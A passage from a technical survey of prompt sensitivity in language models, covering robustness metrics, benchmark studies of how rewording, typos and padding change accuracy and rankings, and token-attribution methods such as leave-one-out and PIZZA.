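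Errica, Siracusano and colleagues (2024), in *What Did I Do Wrong?*, propose a pair of metrics for classification, in which the model assigns each input to one of $C$ classes. Let $q(c \mid x)$ be the average probability of class $c$ for input $x$ over all the wordings. Their sensitivity metric is the entropy of this average distribution, scaled to run from 0 to 1:

$$S(x) = -\frac{1}{\ln C} \sum_{c=1}^{C} q(c \mid x) \ln q(c \mid x).$$

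The score is 0 if every wording leads to the same class and 1 if all the classes are equally common, so Model A scores 0 and Model B scores 1. Calculating it doesn't require correct answers, so a developer can use it to find problem inputs before anyone has labeled them. Errica and colleagues had Llama 3 sort questions by the type of answer they called for, using 30 wordings of the instructions. The ten most sensitive questions all asked for dates, such as "When was the telephone invented?" After the researchers added a sentence telling the model that dates count as numbers, accuracy across those ten questions and 30 wordings rose from 51% to 86%.

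This metric also measures uncertainty unrelated to the prompt's wording. If a model answered "true" half the time under every prompt, it would score 1 even though every prompt had the same effect. Errica and colleagues largely avoid this by setting the temperature to zero. With sampling, a tester could subtract the average entropy under the individual prompts.

Their second metric, consistency, compares two inputs $x$ and $x'$ that belong to the same class:

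$$C(x, x') = 1 - \frac{1}{2} \sum_{c=1}^{C} \left| q(c \mid x) - q(c \mid x') \right|.$$

Consistency is 1 if the model treats the two inputs identically. The tester needs labels to know which inputs belong together, but consistency, like other stability metrics, compares the model's answers with one another, not with the truth. Model A answers "true" to both false statements, so its consistency on them is 1 and its accuracy is zero. Model B's consistency is also 1, since all its items have the same even split between "true" and "false". Consistency is therefore useful only alongside sensitivity and accuracy.

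POSIX, the index that Chatterjee and colleagues propose, uses log-probabilities. For prompts $x_1, \dots, x_N$ that make the same request, let $y_j$ be the response to $x_j$ and $L_j$ its length in tokens. Then

$$\psi = \frac{1}{N(N-1)} \sum_{j} \sum_{i \neq j} \frac{\left| \log p(y_j \mid x_i) - \log p(y_j \mid x_j) \right|}{L_j}.$$

The quantity $\psi$ measures how much each response's log-probability per token changes when another prompt replaces the one that produced it. POSIX is the average of $\psi$ over the requests in a dataset.

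In the renewable-resource example, the doubled space left the greedy answer unchanged, but $\psi$ is $|\log(0.60/0.70)|$, or 0.15. With the stretched letters, the greedy answer changed to "aluminum" and $\psi$ is larger:

$$\psi = \tfrac{1}{2}\left( \left|\log \tfrac{0.35}{0.70}\right| + \left|\log \tfrac{0.20}{0.45}\right| \right) \approx 0.75.$$

POSIX can therefore detect a shift before the answer changes, and it also works for long completions. But the tester needs the log-probability of any chosen text under any prompt. In practice, this usually requires the model's weights, because a service that returns log-probabilities only for the text it generates isn't enough. The number of log-probabilities also grows with the square of the number of prompts, so 21 versions of one request require 441.

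The index has no upper limit and can't be read as a share of answers. It can also rise even when the meaning of the response stays the same. Chatterjee and colleagues note that two responses can mean the same thing in different words and still have very different probabilities under each other's prompts. Changing the template can have a similar effect. If one template labels the answer choices with letters and another with Roman numerals, the response "B" becomes unlikely under the second even if the model picks the same choice.

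### Comparing model rankings

Someone choosing between models may care less about how much the scores move than about whether the order changes. Spearman's rank correlation measures this. If $K$ models are ranked under two prompts, with no ties, and $d_k$ is the difference between model $k$'s two ranks,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \sum_k d_k^2}{K(K^2 - 1)}.$$

Spearman's rank correlation, $\rho$, measures how closely two rankings of the same models agree. It is 1 if the order is identical and −1 if it is reversed. With six models, swapping two neighbors gives 0.94. Hua and colleagues average $\rho$ over every pair of templates, while Romanou and colleagues compare the ranking on the original prompts with the ranking after each edit.

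Rank correlation ignores the size of the differences. If an edit lowers every model's score by 20 points, $\rho$ is still 1. Two nearly equal models can also swap ranks because of a single question. To avoid this second problem, Sclar and colleagues calculate how often a model that leads by at least $d$ points under one format trails by at least $d$ points under another. With $d$ set to 2 points, this happened 14% of the time for the 13-billion- and 70-billion-parameter versions of LLaMA-2.

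### Can a tester predict sensitivity from the prompt alone?

All these metrics require running many versions of each prompt, so predicting which wordings are unreliable would save a lot of work. To test whether this is possible, Razavi, Soltangheis and colleagues (2025) created a dataset called PromptSET in *Benchmarking Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models*. They took 11,469 questions from the question-answering datasets TriviaQA and HotpotQA and had language models write nine rewordings of each. They recorded whether two small models, LLaMA 3.1 8B and Mistral-NeMo, correctly answered each of the 114,690 original and reworded questions. The task is to predict from a prompt whether a model will answer it correctly.

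Razavi and colleagues tried to predict whether a model would answer a prompt correctly by asking language models directly, training a text classifier, and adapting methods that estimate how well a search query will work. On TriviaQA the best method was right about 66% of the time. Going by the reported error rates, always predicting failure would have been right 52% to 55% of the time. On HotpotQA the best method was right 71% of the time, but always predicting failure would have been right 89% of the time, because the models answered only about 11% of the prompts correctly. Asking LLaMA helped little because it predicted success for nearly every TriviaQA prompt.

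Even a good result on PromptSET wouldn't quite show that sensitivity is predictable. A predictor can do well by recognizing hard questions, which a model may get wrong however they are worded. Cao and colleagues tested the narrower problem of telling which of two wordings of the same request would get the better response. They found no reliable signal:

- Perplexity, a measure of how unlikely a model finds a text, correlated positively with performance about as often as negatively.
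- A small network trained on Llama-2-7B-chat's internal activations did little better than chance.
- Given the best and worst wordings of a request, ChatGPT chose the better one 51% of the time and Llama-2-70B-chat 59%.

Cao and colleagues ranked the wordings of each request by how well each of seven models performed, then measured the agreement between models with Kendall's W, which runs from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). The average was 0.24. On this evidence, a tester can't tell from the wording alone which prompts will fail on a given model, and has to run them to find out. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently.

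### Choosing a metric

The right metric depends on the decision it supports. For most tests with an answer key, accuracy and PromptSensiScore are a good starting point, because together they measure how often the model is right and how often rewording changes that. The brittleness score can be computed from the same grid without more model runs, but it is easy to misread without the accuracy beside it. With any metric, testers should report the number of prompts and repeat some of them unchanged to measure the variation between runs.

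| Purpose | Metric | What the tester needs |
|---|---|---|
| Check how much a benchmark score depends on the template | Spread or standard deviation | Graded answers |
| Estimate how often rewording makes a right answer wrong, or the reverse | PromptSensiScore | Graded answers |
| Estimate how badly a model can do on an unlucky wording | Worst-prompt performance | Graded answers and a fixed number of wordings |
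| Separate the effect of wording from the difficulty of the items | Brittleness score | Graded answers, ideally from repeated runs |
| Find unstable inputs before labeling them | Variation ratio, or the sensitivity metric of Errica and colleagues | Text from tasks with a fixed set of answers |
| Detect shifts that don't yet change the answer | POSIX | Log-probabilities for any chosen text |
| Check whether a choice between models depends on the prompt | Rank correlation, with the score differences | Graded answers from several models |

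## How sensitive are current models, and how much is due to scoring?

Two recent studies seem to conflict, in large part because they edited prompts in different ways. Hua and colleagues, who reworded the instructions around a question, conclude that much of the prompt sensitivity in earlier work came from how researchers scored the answers. Romanou and colleagues, who also added typos, stray spaces and quotation marks, find that meaning-preserving edits can account for up to half of the variance in a model's results.

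### Rewording the instructions

Hua and colleagues used GPT-4o to write 12 templates for their multiple-choice benchmarks and 12 for each open-ended one. The multiple-choice templates keep the question the same but change the instructions, the option labels ("A", "[A]", "Option 1") and the requested answer format. The researchers ran seven models, including Gemma-2-9B, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, on six benchmarks and compared two scoring methods.

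The first scoring method was a conventional rule for each benchmark. For multiple-choice questions, this was log-likelihood scoring, which compares the log-probabilities of the answer options and counts the most likely one as the model's choice, without the model writing an answer. For NarrativeQA, a set of questions about stories, the rule counts words shared with the reference answer, so "Fifty years" gets half marks if the reference answer is "50 years". In the second method, Gemini 2.0 Flash read the model's written answer and judged whether it matched the correct one.

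With log-likelihood scoring, Gemma-2's accuracy on ARC-Challenge ranged from 25% to 90% across templates, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. With the judge, the standard deviation was half a percentage point. Guessing would give 25% accuracy on four-option questions, so the lowest score is a poor measure of Gemma-2's knowledge.

The effect also appears in older models. For Llama-2-7B-Chat, released in 2023, using the judge reduced the standard deviation from 14 points to 1.8. Some of the sensitivity that researchers attributed to older models may therefore have come from the scoring.

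The table shows how well the model rankings agreed between templates, measured by average rank correlation. For the last column, human annotators graded one model's answers to 50 questions per benchmark under all 12 templates.

| Benchmark | Rank correlation, conventional rule | Rank correlation, judge | Questions with the same grade under all 12 templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 86% |
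| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 | 80% |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 | 52% |
| NarrativeQA | 0.59 | 0.87 | 66% |
| MATH | 0.96 | 0.96 | 68% |
| SimpleQA | no rule available | 0.81 | 88% |

The MATH row shows that stable scoring doesn't require a judge model. That benchmark's scoring rule uses algebra software to recognize equivalent expressions, and the resulting rankings are as stable as those from a judge model.

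For the multiple-choice benchmarks, the judge grades what the model writes, while log-likelihood scoring uses the probabilities of options that the model might never have written. We therefore can't tell how much of the improvement comes from more flexible grading and how much from looking at a different output. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) gives a reason to distrust the probabilities, which depend partly on how each option is phrased. Scoring each option by its most likely paraphrase narrowed the gap between models' English and Spanish results, even for models with 120 billion parameters.

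Judges can make mistakes too. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) gave two judge models two equivalent sets of instructions and found that some verdicts changed, especially on borderline questions, but it tested only ten questions. Hua and colleagues gave their judge the correct answer, which leaves less room for interpretation. Its agreement with the human majority was 0.92, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, and using GPT-4o mini as the judge on ARC-Challenge gave nearly the same results.

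### Stable averages can hide changed answers

The human grades show that the judge was reliable, but the last column of the table also shows a good deal of instability across templates. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the answers to 24 of the 50 questions were right under some templates and wrong under others. Across all six benchmarks, the share was 27%. Hua and colleagues nevertheless present the human grades as further evidence that templates hardly matter.

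An average can stay almost constant despite this many changes. Suppose that on a test of 1,000 questions, 480 have an even chance of being right under any given template, independently of one another, and the rest never change. The standard deviation of the accuracy across templates is then

$$\frac{\sqrt{480 \times 0.5 \times 0.5}}{1000} \approx 0.011,$$

or about 1.1 percentage points. Nearly half the answers are unstable, but the gains and losses almost cancel. Someone comparing models on a long test can reasonably ignore this instability. Someone who asks a single question can't.

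The GPQA result probably reflects the difficulty of the questions more than the templates. Gemma-2 is a small model, and when it is unsure of an answer, a slight change in the prompt can change its choice. But it can't have been guessing on every question, because independent guesses among four options would get the same grade 12 times in a row on only about 3% of questions.

### Damaging the text

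None of the templates that Hua and colleagues list contains a typo or padding, so we can't use their results to judge how models handle messy text. Romanou and colleagues tested this with Brittlebench, applying 15 kinds of edit to six multiple-choice benchmarks. They tested Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5 and six open models from the Llama and Qwen families.

GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases, and almost none failed the check for preserved meaning described earlier. About 98% of the human ratings were 4 or 5 on a five-point quality scale.

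The table shows the average accuracy loss, in percentage points, for eight of the edits when the prompt has no worked examples. A negative number means accuracy rose.

| Edit | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5 | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-8B | Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Accuracy before editing (%)* | *78.6* | *74.0* | *81.5* | *78.5* | *66.4* | *43.5* |
| Typos | 4.3 | 9.3 | 7.5 | 8.5 | 7.5 | 9.3 |
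| Function words deleted | 4.6 | 8.3 | 5.1 | 5.9 | 7.0 | 6.2 |
| Runs of extra spaces | 6.5 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 5.5 | 9.4 |
| Words split in two | 1.9 | 3.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.4 | 6.3 |
| Quotation marks before and after | 1.9 | 0.8 | 4.6 | 16.5 | 6.7 | 21.6 |
| Blank lines before and after | −1.0 | 0.1 | 2.0 | 1.6 | −0.3 | 3.3 |
| Persona added | 1.0 | 4.0 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 14.8 |
| Free paraphrase | −0.1 | 4.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | −3.2 |

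In Brittlebench, typos lowered every model's accuracy, with losses of 4 to 9 points. The default setting adds many typos, so these losses are for badly damaged text. When the researchers varied the number of typos for two of the larger open models, accuracy fell fairly steadily as the number rose.

The effect of padding varied much more across models. Adding five quotation marks on either side of the prompt lowered the two commercial models' accuracy by less than 2 points, while Llama 3.1 8B lost half its accuracy.

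The two studies agree that paraphrasing does not lower most models' average accuracy by much. Hua and colleagues reworded the instructions, and Romanou and colleagues reworded the questions. In Brittlebench, when the prompt contained no worked examples, no kind of paraphrase lowered the accuracy of any model except GPT-5 by more than 1.2 points. With worked examples, some losses were larger, up to 3.15 points for Qwen3-8B and 4.25 for Llama 3.1 70B. GPT-5 lost between 4.6 and 5.7 points without worked examples, but the loss varied so much between benchmarks that the 95% confidence interval for the larger figure runs from 0.7 to 12.4. Romanou and colleagues point out that a language model's paraphrases may be easier to read than ordinary text because they standardize the wording. Paraphrases by real users could therefore lower accuracy more.

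Other recent work also finds that typos are among the most harmful small edits:

- *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) had 41 open models work out what users wanted from short messages. Lowercasing the text did no measurable harm, while typos did the most. Qwen2-7B was the most accurate model on clean text but lost nearly nine times as much accuracy to typos as Qwen2.5-7B.
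- *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (2026) found that heavy keyboard typos in French cost six models between 0.9 and 4.0 points.
- In *LANTERN* (2026), more typos steadily lowered accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, but there was no clear pattern on GPQA.

Larger losses appear on math problems. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, swapping two letters in 10% of the words lowered Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, from 84.5% to 56.9%. Inserting "um" or "you know" had almost no effect.

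But the swaps could also alter numbers, and changing "12" to "21" changes the question. Across four models, 77% of correct answers became wrong when an edit involved a number, compared with 33% otherwise. Some of the lost accuracy is therefore appropriate, because the question had changed. Romanou and colleagues avoid this by keeping typos out of mathematical expressions.

### How much of Brittlebench's result is scoring?

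For multiple-choice questions, Brittlebench lets the model reason first and tells it to put the letter of its answer inside a tag. A program then extracts the letter. Unlike log-likelihood scoring, this method scores an answer the model wrote, but a model that gives the right answer without the tag gets no credit.

Some of the largest losses look like failures of this kind. With worked examples in the prompt, quotation-mark padding reduced Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from 33% to 11%. Random guessing would score at least 20% on most of these benchmarks, so the scoring program probably couldn't find an answer in many of the completions.

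The math results raise the same suspicion. Romanou and colleagues report 54% accuracy for Llama 3.3 70B on unedited GSM8K problems, while *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* reports 95% for the same model on 100 GSM8K problems. This 41-point gap is too large to be explained by the choice of problems, and probably comes from differences in the instructions or in how each program finds the final answer. We should therefore be cautious about Brittlebench's finding that padding lowered Qwen3-32B's score on GSM8K by 45 points.

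The cause is easier to see on HumanEval, a set of programming tasks. Word-level edits reduced Qwen3-32B's success rate from 37% to 1% and Llama 3.3 70B's from 48% to 2%. Both models copied the damage into their programs, producing lines such as `return numbe r - i nt(numbe r)`, so the code couldn't run even though its logic was intact.

A formatting failure is a change in the model's output, and it matters to any software that has to read the answer, but it isn't evidence that the model can no longer solve the problem. The losses from typos are harder to attribute to formatting, because they are similar across models from four companies and other researchers find them with different tests. Having a judge rescore Brittlebench's completions would show how much of each loss is due to formatting.

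Romanou and colleagues ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, so their results don't show the best it can do. In this setting, its accuracy on unedited prompts was lower than that of Qwen3-4B, a far smaller model.

Because the researchers ran each prompt only once, the brittleness score also includes random variation. The losses in the table are less affected, since random variation largely cancels out in an average over thousands of questions. How much random variation affects the brittleness score depends on the model. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) sent identical prompts ten times and measured agreement between the answers on a scale where 1 is perfect. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash scored at least 0.97, while GPT-5.4 mini scored 0.60 on one survey question and 0.77 on another.

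With that caution, the prompt's share of the variance was roughly half for most of the open models and more than a quarter for the commercial ones. It was above half on MMLU and GPQA and lower on the other four benchmarks. Romanou and colleagues suggest that models' knowledge on these two tests has become so similar that they now differ mainly in robustness. For GPQA, guessing is at least as plausible an explanation, since it also raises the brittleness score. Hua and colleagues' annotators also found GPQA to be the least stable benchmark.

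### Can an edit change which model comes first?

In Brittlebench, a single edit changed the ranking of the six open models in 63% of cases. This includes cases where only two neighboring models swapped places, which can happen when their scores are close. For example, Llama 3.3 70B led Llama 3.1 70B by 1.7 points on the original prompts, and all three kinds of paraphrase reversed their order.

The average rank correlation with the original order better shows how much the rankings changed. Without worked examples, it ranged from 0.91 for spaces around punctuation to 0.63 for blank lines before and after the prompt. Some reversals were large. For example, Qwen3-8B led Qwen3-4B by 2.8 points on the original prompts but trailed it by 6.5 points with quotation marks added. The two commercial models kept their order, with Claude Opus 4.5 averaging higher than GPT-5 under every edit.

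Small gaps between models explain many ranking changes. *Check The Scoreboard* (2026) tested 31 models on 1,000 ARC questions with two versions of the instructions. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.93, yet GPT-OSS-120B fell from 10th place to 19th. Its accuracy dropped from 96.8% to 96.0%, a difference of eight questions. Each question was run only once, so chance alone could produce a change that small.

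Some changes to the scoring rule moved the rankings more than the rewording did. The paper borrowed several rules from school exams and compared each ranking with the one from ordinary accuracy:

| Change to the test | Rank correlation with the original |
|---|---|
| Options numbered instead of lettered | 0.98 |
| Options shuffled | 0.96 |
| Points lost for wrong answers, with the option to abstain | 0.94 |
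| Instructions reworded | 0.93 |
| Repeated attempts until the answer is right | 0.86 |
| Probability assigned to every option | 0.86 |
| Wrong options eliminated | 0.80 |

These rules are designed to reward different skills, such as judging one's own confidence, so a change in ranking isn't necessarily a mistake. But they can also penalize a model for struggling with the response format. Llama 3.1 70B answered 88.5% of the questions correctly under the ordinary rule but scored zero when it had to assign probabilities. A model that knows the subject that well would be unlikely to score zero if it had understood the format.

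A lead of a point or two on a benchmark is therefore weak evidence for choosing one model over another, because it may disappear under a new prompt template or in a second run with the same one.

### Do size, reasoning and newer models help?

Larger models seem somewhat less sensitive, though the evidence is mixed. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) reports that sensitivity falls as models get larger within a series, and that models trained to follow instructions are usually less sensitive than versions without that training. *LANTERN* finds no clear relationship between size and sensitivity.

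Romanou and colleagues argue that scale does not solve the problem, and their brittleness scores are similar for large and small models. Their accuracy figures are consistent with a modest benefit from scale. Typos lowered the accuracy of the three Qwen models by 9.3, 8.5 and 7.5 points, from the smallest model to the largest. But with quotation marks, the middle model did much worse than the smallest.

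Letting a model reason before it answers raises accuracy more clearly than it improves stability. Romanou and colleagues tested chain-of-thought prompting, which asks the model to write out its reasoning, on Claude Opus 4.5 with three damaging prompt edits. Reasoning corrected 3,413 wrong answers and made 1,454 correct answers wrong. The edits lowered accuracy by 2.79 points without reasoning and by 2.38 points with it, a difference of only 0.41 points. GPT-5, used as a judge, also rated the reasoning slightly lower when the prompt had been edited.

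*Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* found the opposite effect in GPT-5.4. Keyboard typos lowered the model's score by 9.3 points with reasoning off and by 14.7 points with reasoning set to high. The test used only 100 questions from each of four benchmarks, so the difference is about 22 answers, and one benchmark was GSM8K, where a typo can change a number. Together, the two results give no good reason to expect reasoning to make a model less sensitive to typos.

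Edits can also compound. When Romanou and colleagues applied two edits in a row to MMLU questions, some pairs lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy by as much as 45 points, and the order of the edits affected the result. The experiment used only this model, which was unusually sensitive to quotation marks.

Most of these models are no longer the newest. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models, 16 of which came out after late July 2026. The researchers wrote easy questions, such as counting the mugs in a picture, arranged them in groups of four closely related prompts, and ran each prompt six times. The five best models were right on 96% to 98% of single attempts. The researchers also used the six runs to estimate the chance that a model would get all 16 attempts right if it tried each prompt in a group four times. This chance averaged 85.8% for the same five models.

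If a model failed 3% of the time at random, it would get all 16 attempts right only 61% of the time ($0.97^{16} \approx 0.61$). The real figure is much higher, so the failures must be concentrated in certain groups of questions. Visual tasks accounted for 73% of the wrong answers.

These results don't measure prompt sensitivity in the strict sense, because Kelly and colleagues kept only prompts that had made at least one earlier model fail, and some variants have a different correct answer from the original. The study suggests that scoring errors can be a small part of the remaining problem. Gemini 3.1 Pro graded the answers against a reference, and Claude Fable 5.2 reviewed those marked wrong and flagged only 3% as possibly right.

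Ordinary paraphrases still appear to have little effect. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) used Gemini 3.8 Flash to reword short dilemmas, such as whether to move a dog or a watercolor out of the rain first. Across 262 pairs of prompts, the rewording caused no statistically reliable shift in the choices of any of the four models tested.

### Would people do any better?

People's answers also depend on how a question is worded. Li, Papay and Klinger (2025), in *Are Humans as Brittle as Large Language Models?*, gave the same reworded instructions to five open models and to paid annotators. The annotators rated how offensive a text was or chose the emotion it expressed. Ten people answered each version for each text, and nobody saw more than one version of the same task. The models answered each version 100 times.

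For each rewording, Li and colleagues used the Jensen–Shannon divergence to measure how far the answers moved from those given under the original instructions. The average was 0.32 for people and 0.22 for the models. They attribute the higher human figure mainly to the small groups. Two groups of ten people will differ even if they read identical instructions, so the higher figure doesn't mean that people were more sensitive.

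In the offensiveness task, some edits barely affected the models and others changed their answers greatly. The models' figures ranged from 0.03 to 0.57, while the human figure stayed between 0.29 and 0.35 whatever the edit.

Li and colleagues also tested whether each rewording shifted the human answers by more than chance. Eight of the 18 did, compared with about one expected by chance. The clearest shifts came from changing the set of labels people could choose from, which also had some of the largest effects on the models.

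The paper concludes that people cope better than models with typos and reversed label order. Its tests support a weaker claim, that people were less affected than the models but still affected. Reversing the labels significantly changed people's offensiveness ratings, and misspelling the labels significantly changed which emotion they chose. These tasks also have no single correct answer, so the results don't show whether typos would lower people's exam scores as much as they lowered the models' scores in Brittlebench.

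## How do tools score prompt tokens one at a time?

The tests described so far measure how often edits change a model's answers, but not which words an answer depends on. Leave-one-out, the method used on "renewable" earlier, finds those words by removing one token at a time. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, define the attribution score of each piece of a prompt as a difference between two log-probabilities. For a single token it is

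$$a_i = \log p(y \mid x) - \log p(y \mid x_{\setminus i}),$$

where $y$ is the original completion and $x_{\setminus i}$ is the prompt $x$ without token $i$. A positive score means that the token made the completion more likely. A negative score means that the completion becomes more likely without it.

The tester places the original completion after the shortened prompt, and the model computes the probability of every completion token in a single pass, without generating new text. This is called a likelihood evaluation. Log-probabilities add up across the completion tokens, and so do the scores, so the tester can also see which prompt token affected which completion token.

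Suppose a model answers the prompt "Please translate 'cat' into French" with "le chat". The probabilities are invented.

| Version of the prompt | P("le") | P("chat" after "le") | Score for "le" | Score for "chat" | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.50 | 0.90 | | | |
| "cat" deleted | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 3.81 | 4.03 |
| "French" deleted | 0.05 | 0.60 | 2.30 | 0.41 | 2.71 |
| "into" deleted | 0.48 | 0.90 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
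| "Please" deleted | 0.60 | 0.90 | −0.18 | 0.00 | −0.18 |

The word "cat" gets the highest score, nearly all of it from its effect on "chat", while "French" mostly affects "le". "Please" gets a negative score, perhaps because a polite request makes the model slightly more likely to open with "Sure".

Small words sometimes score surprisingly high. In an example from *Do Language Models Know Which Words Steer Their Reasoning?* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026), deleting "and" from the preceding text lowered the probability of "complete" as the next word from 14.4% to 8.5%, which gave "and" a score of 0.53. The most likely next word was then "significant", at 12.1%.

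Asking a model which words matter can't replace this test, because models often answer incorrectly. Jiang and colleagues collected words in the models' written reasoning whose deletion changed the most likely next word, then asked the same models whether deleting them would make a difference. Depending on the model and benchmark, two Qwen-3.5 models wrongly answered no for 31% to 80% of these words, and two Gemma-3 models did so for 11% to 46%. The models also answered no for many high-scoring words in the prompt, but that question included a hint that common function words are usually filler.

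A high score shows that the completion depends on a word, but it doesn't show that this dependence is a mistake. When Jiang and colleagues suppressed the highest-scoring word in each GSM8K problem, Qwen-3.5-4B's accuracy fell from 72.3% to 44.2%, most likely because that word was often a number needed to solve the problem. Suppressing a randomly chosen candidate word left accuracy almost unchanged, at 73.5%.

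### What goes in the token's place

Deleting a token shifts every later token one position earlier and may make the sentence ungrammatical, so the score reflects these side effects as well as the lost information.

A tester with the model's weights can remove a token's influence without shifting the positions of the others. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (Liaw, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) does this by masking the token in every calculation of attention, the mechanism through which a model draws on earlier tokens when it processes a later one. Jiang and colleagues use deletion to decide which word to suppress, then suppress it by setting its stored attention data to zero. Zeroing is less thorough than masking, because later prompt tokens have already absorbed some of the word's information. When they used zeroing to choose the word as well, it led to the same word as deletion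 on more than 90% of questions.

Testers without access to the model's weights can put a placeholder in the text, but the placeholder is also part of the model's input, so the score may depend on which one they choose. Researchers who make saliency maps for images have a similar problem. *Believe The HiPe* (2021) tested three ways of filling in a hidden region and found that the local average color did about 1% better on one benchmark than a blank or blurred patch, but it describes the best way to alter an input as an open question.

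Replacing a token with a near neighbor, such as a synonym, measures how much the exact word matters, while deleting it measures how much its information contributes. Replacing "renewable" with "sustainable" in the question about trees and aluminum should barely change the answer, so "renewable" gets a low score even though the answer depends on it. A neighbor can also change the meaning. "Recyclable" is close to "renewable", but aluminum is recyclable, so a large change in the answer would be correct.

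Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, avoid choosing a replacement by averaging over every token in the model's vocabulary. Their score is

$$A_i = \log \frac{p(y \mid x)}{\sum_v w(v)\, p(y \mid x_{i \to v})},$$

where $x_{i \to v}$ is the prompt with token $v$ in position $i$, and $w(v)$ is the probability of finding $v$ there given the rest of the prompt. A language model predicts only from left to right, so it doesn't supply $w(v)$ directly. Bayes' rule gives it from two quantities that the model does supply:

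$$w(v) \propto p(v \mid x_{<i}) \; p(x_{>i} \mid x_{<i}, v).$$

The first factor is the probability of $v$ after the earlier tokens, and the second is the probability of the later tokens once $v$ is in place.

Suppose only three words could fill the gap in "Which is a \_\_\_ resource, trees or aluminum?"

| Word in the gap | Weight $w(v)$ | P("trees") |
|---|---|---|
| renewable | 0.5 | 0.70 |
| natural | 0.3 | 0.50 |
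| recyclable | 0.2 | 0.15 |

The weighted average of P("trees") is 0.53, so "renewable" scores $\log(0.70/0.53)$, or 0.28. Deleting the word gave 0.34 in the earlier example.

The original token is one of the possible replacements, which limits its score. The average can't be lower than $w(x_i)\,p(y \mid x)$, so $A_i$ can't exceed $-\log w(x_i)$. If the rest of the prompt makes a token 95% predictable, its score is at most about 0.05, however much a different token would have changed the completion. This keeps scores low for predictable filler, but also for important words that are predictable from context.

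A negative score means that the original completion would be more likely, on average, with other tokens in that position. Shilpika and colleagues used one such score to repair a prompt. When they gave Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct a text labeled "Passage" and asked when the Cassini probe was launched, the model gave a muddled answer. The tokenizer had split "Passage" in two, and the second half, "age", had a negative score. The top alternatives for that position included "entence", so they changed the label to "Sentence" and got a more coherent answer, though "Passentence" worked equally well.

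Shilpika and colleagues tested how well attribution scores matched the models' behavior, and averaging usually did about as well as five other attribution methods, or better. The tests covered only seven prompts and six models of at most 1.7 billion parameters, so they don't establish that averaging is better in general.

### PIZZA and models behind an API

For models with public weights, the software library Captum has a built-in leave-one-out method. Captum's *Llama2 LLM Attribution* removes one detail at a time from a description of a man named Dave and measures how the probability of Llama 2's completion changes.

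Many of the most capable models are available only through an API, an interface for sending prompts to a company's servers. *PIZZA* (Rumbelow, 2024) announced Leap's library for scoring the tokens in prompts to these models. PIZZA can delete a token, replace it with a fixed token or swap it for a near neighbor. It then measures the change in either the completion's probability or its meaning, using embeddings to compare meanings.

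The first measure can score a paraphrase as a different answer. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) points out that the probability of the original wording drops sharply if an edit leads the model to express the same idea in other words. The first measure also requires log-probabilities, which many companies don't return. The second measure needs only text and tolerates paraphrases. But it compares newly generated completions, so chance can affect the scores, and it misses any difference the embeddings don't capture.

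*RoPE-LIME* (2026) has the closed model write one completion, which a smaller open model then scores, so the closed model's missing log-probabilities aren't needed. This is much cheaper, but the scores show which words the smaller model would rely on to produce that completion, and the closed model may rely on different ones.

PIZZA uses GPT-2's tokenizer, so the pieces it scores may not match the tokens of the model being tested. It also uses GPT-2's embeddings, so the words it substitutes are close to the original in GPT-2's embedding space.

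To save calls, PIZZA can use hierarchical perturbation, a method from *Believe The HiPe*. The method first edits large, overlapping chunks of the prompt. It then splits only the chunks that score above a threshold (by default, the midpoint of the range of scores) and tests the smaller chunks the same way, down to single tokens.

Suppose only one token in a 64-token prompt matters. If we ignore overlaps and split each chunk in half, the search needs two edits at each of six levels, or 12 in total, instead of one for each of the 64 tokens. If every token matters and the search splits every chunk, it needs 126 edits. Leap estimates that a bad case with overlapping chunks needs about four edits per token.

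The search can also miss important tokens. *Believe The HiPe* acknowledges that the method misses cases where two separate parts of an input have a larger effect together than their individual effects would suggest.

Leap demonstrated PIZZA on a question that GPT-3.5 got wrong. Mary puts an apple in a box labeled "pencils", John enters the room, and the model has to say in one word what John thinks is in the box. John has seen only the label, so the answer should be "pencils". The table gives some of the scores.

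| Part of the prompt | Attribution scores |
|---|---|
| "an apple" | 0.15, 0.36 |
| "pencils" (three tokens) | 0.09, 0.09, 0.09 |
| "Answer in 1 word" | 0.14, 0.26, 0.27, 0.31 |

Leap concluded that "Answer in 1 word" mattered more than the actual contents of the box. The summed scores support this, at 0.98 for the instruction and 0.51 for "an apple". But "apple" has the highest score of any single token in the prompt, so the instruction clearly outscored only the label.

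Even the label's score may not mean much. Nine consecutive tokens, from "box" to "John", all scored 0.09, probably because the hierarchical search stopped before splitting that chunk. If so, PIZZA never separately tested "pencils", the word that should decide the answer.

After Leap changed the instruction, GPT-3.5 answered correctly. This shows how a map can suggest a useful edit, but one corrected answer could also be due to chance.

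### Comparing samples of completions

Distribution-Based Sensitivity Analysis, from *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models*, applies the sampling test described earlier to one word at a time. It has five steps:

1. Choose $k$ near neighbors for each word in the prompt. In the paper's experiments, GPT-4 suggested synonyms.
2. Sample $n$ completions from the original prompt, $Y$, and $n$ from each version with a neighbor swapped in, $Y'$. Convert them all into embeddings.
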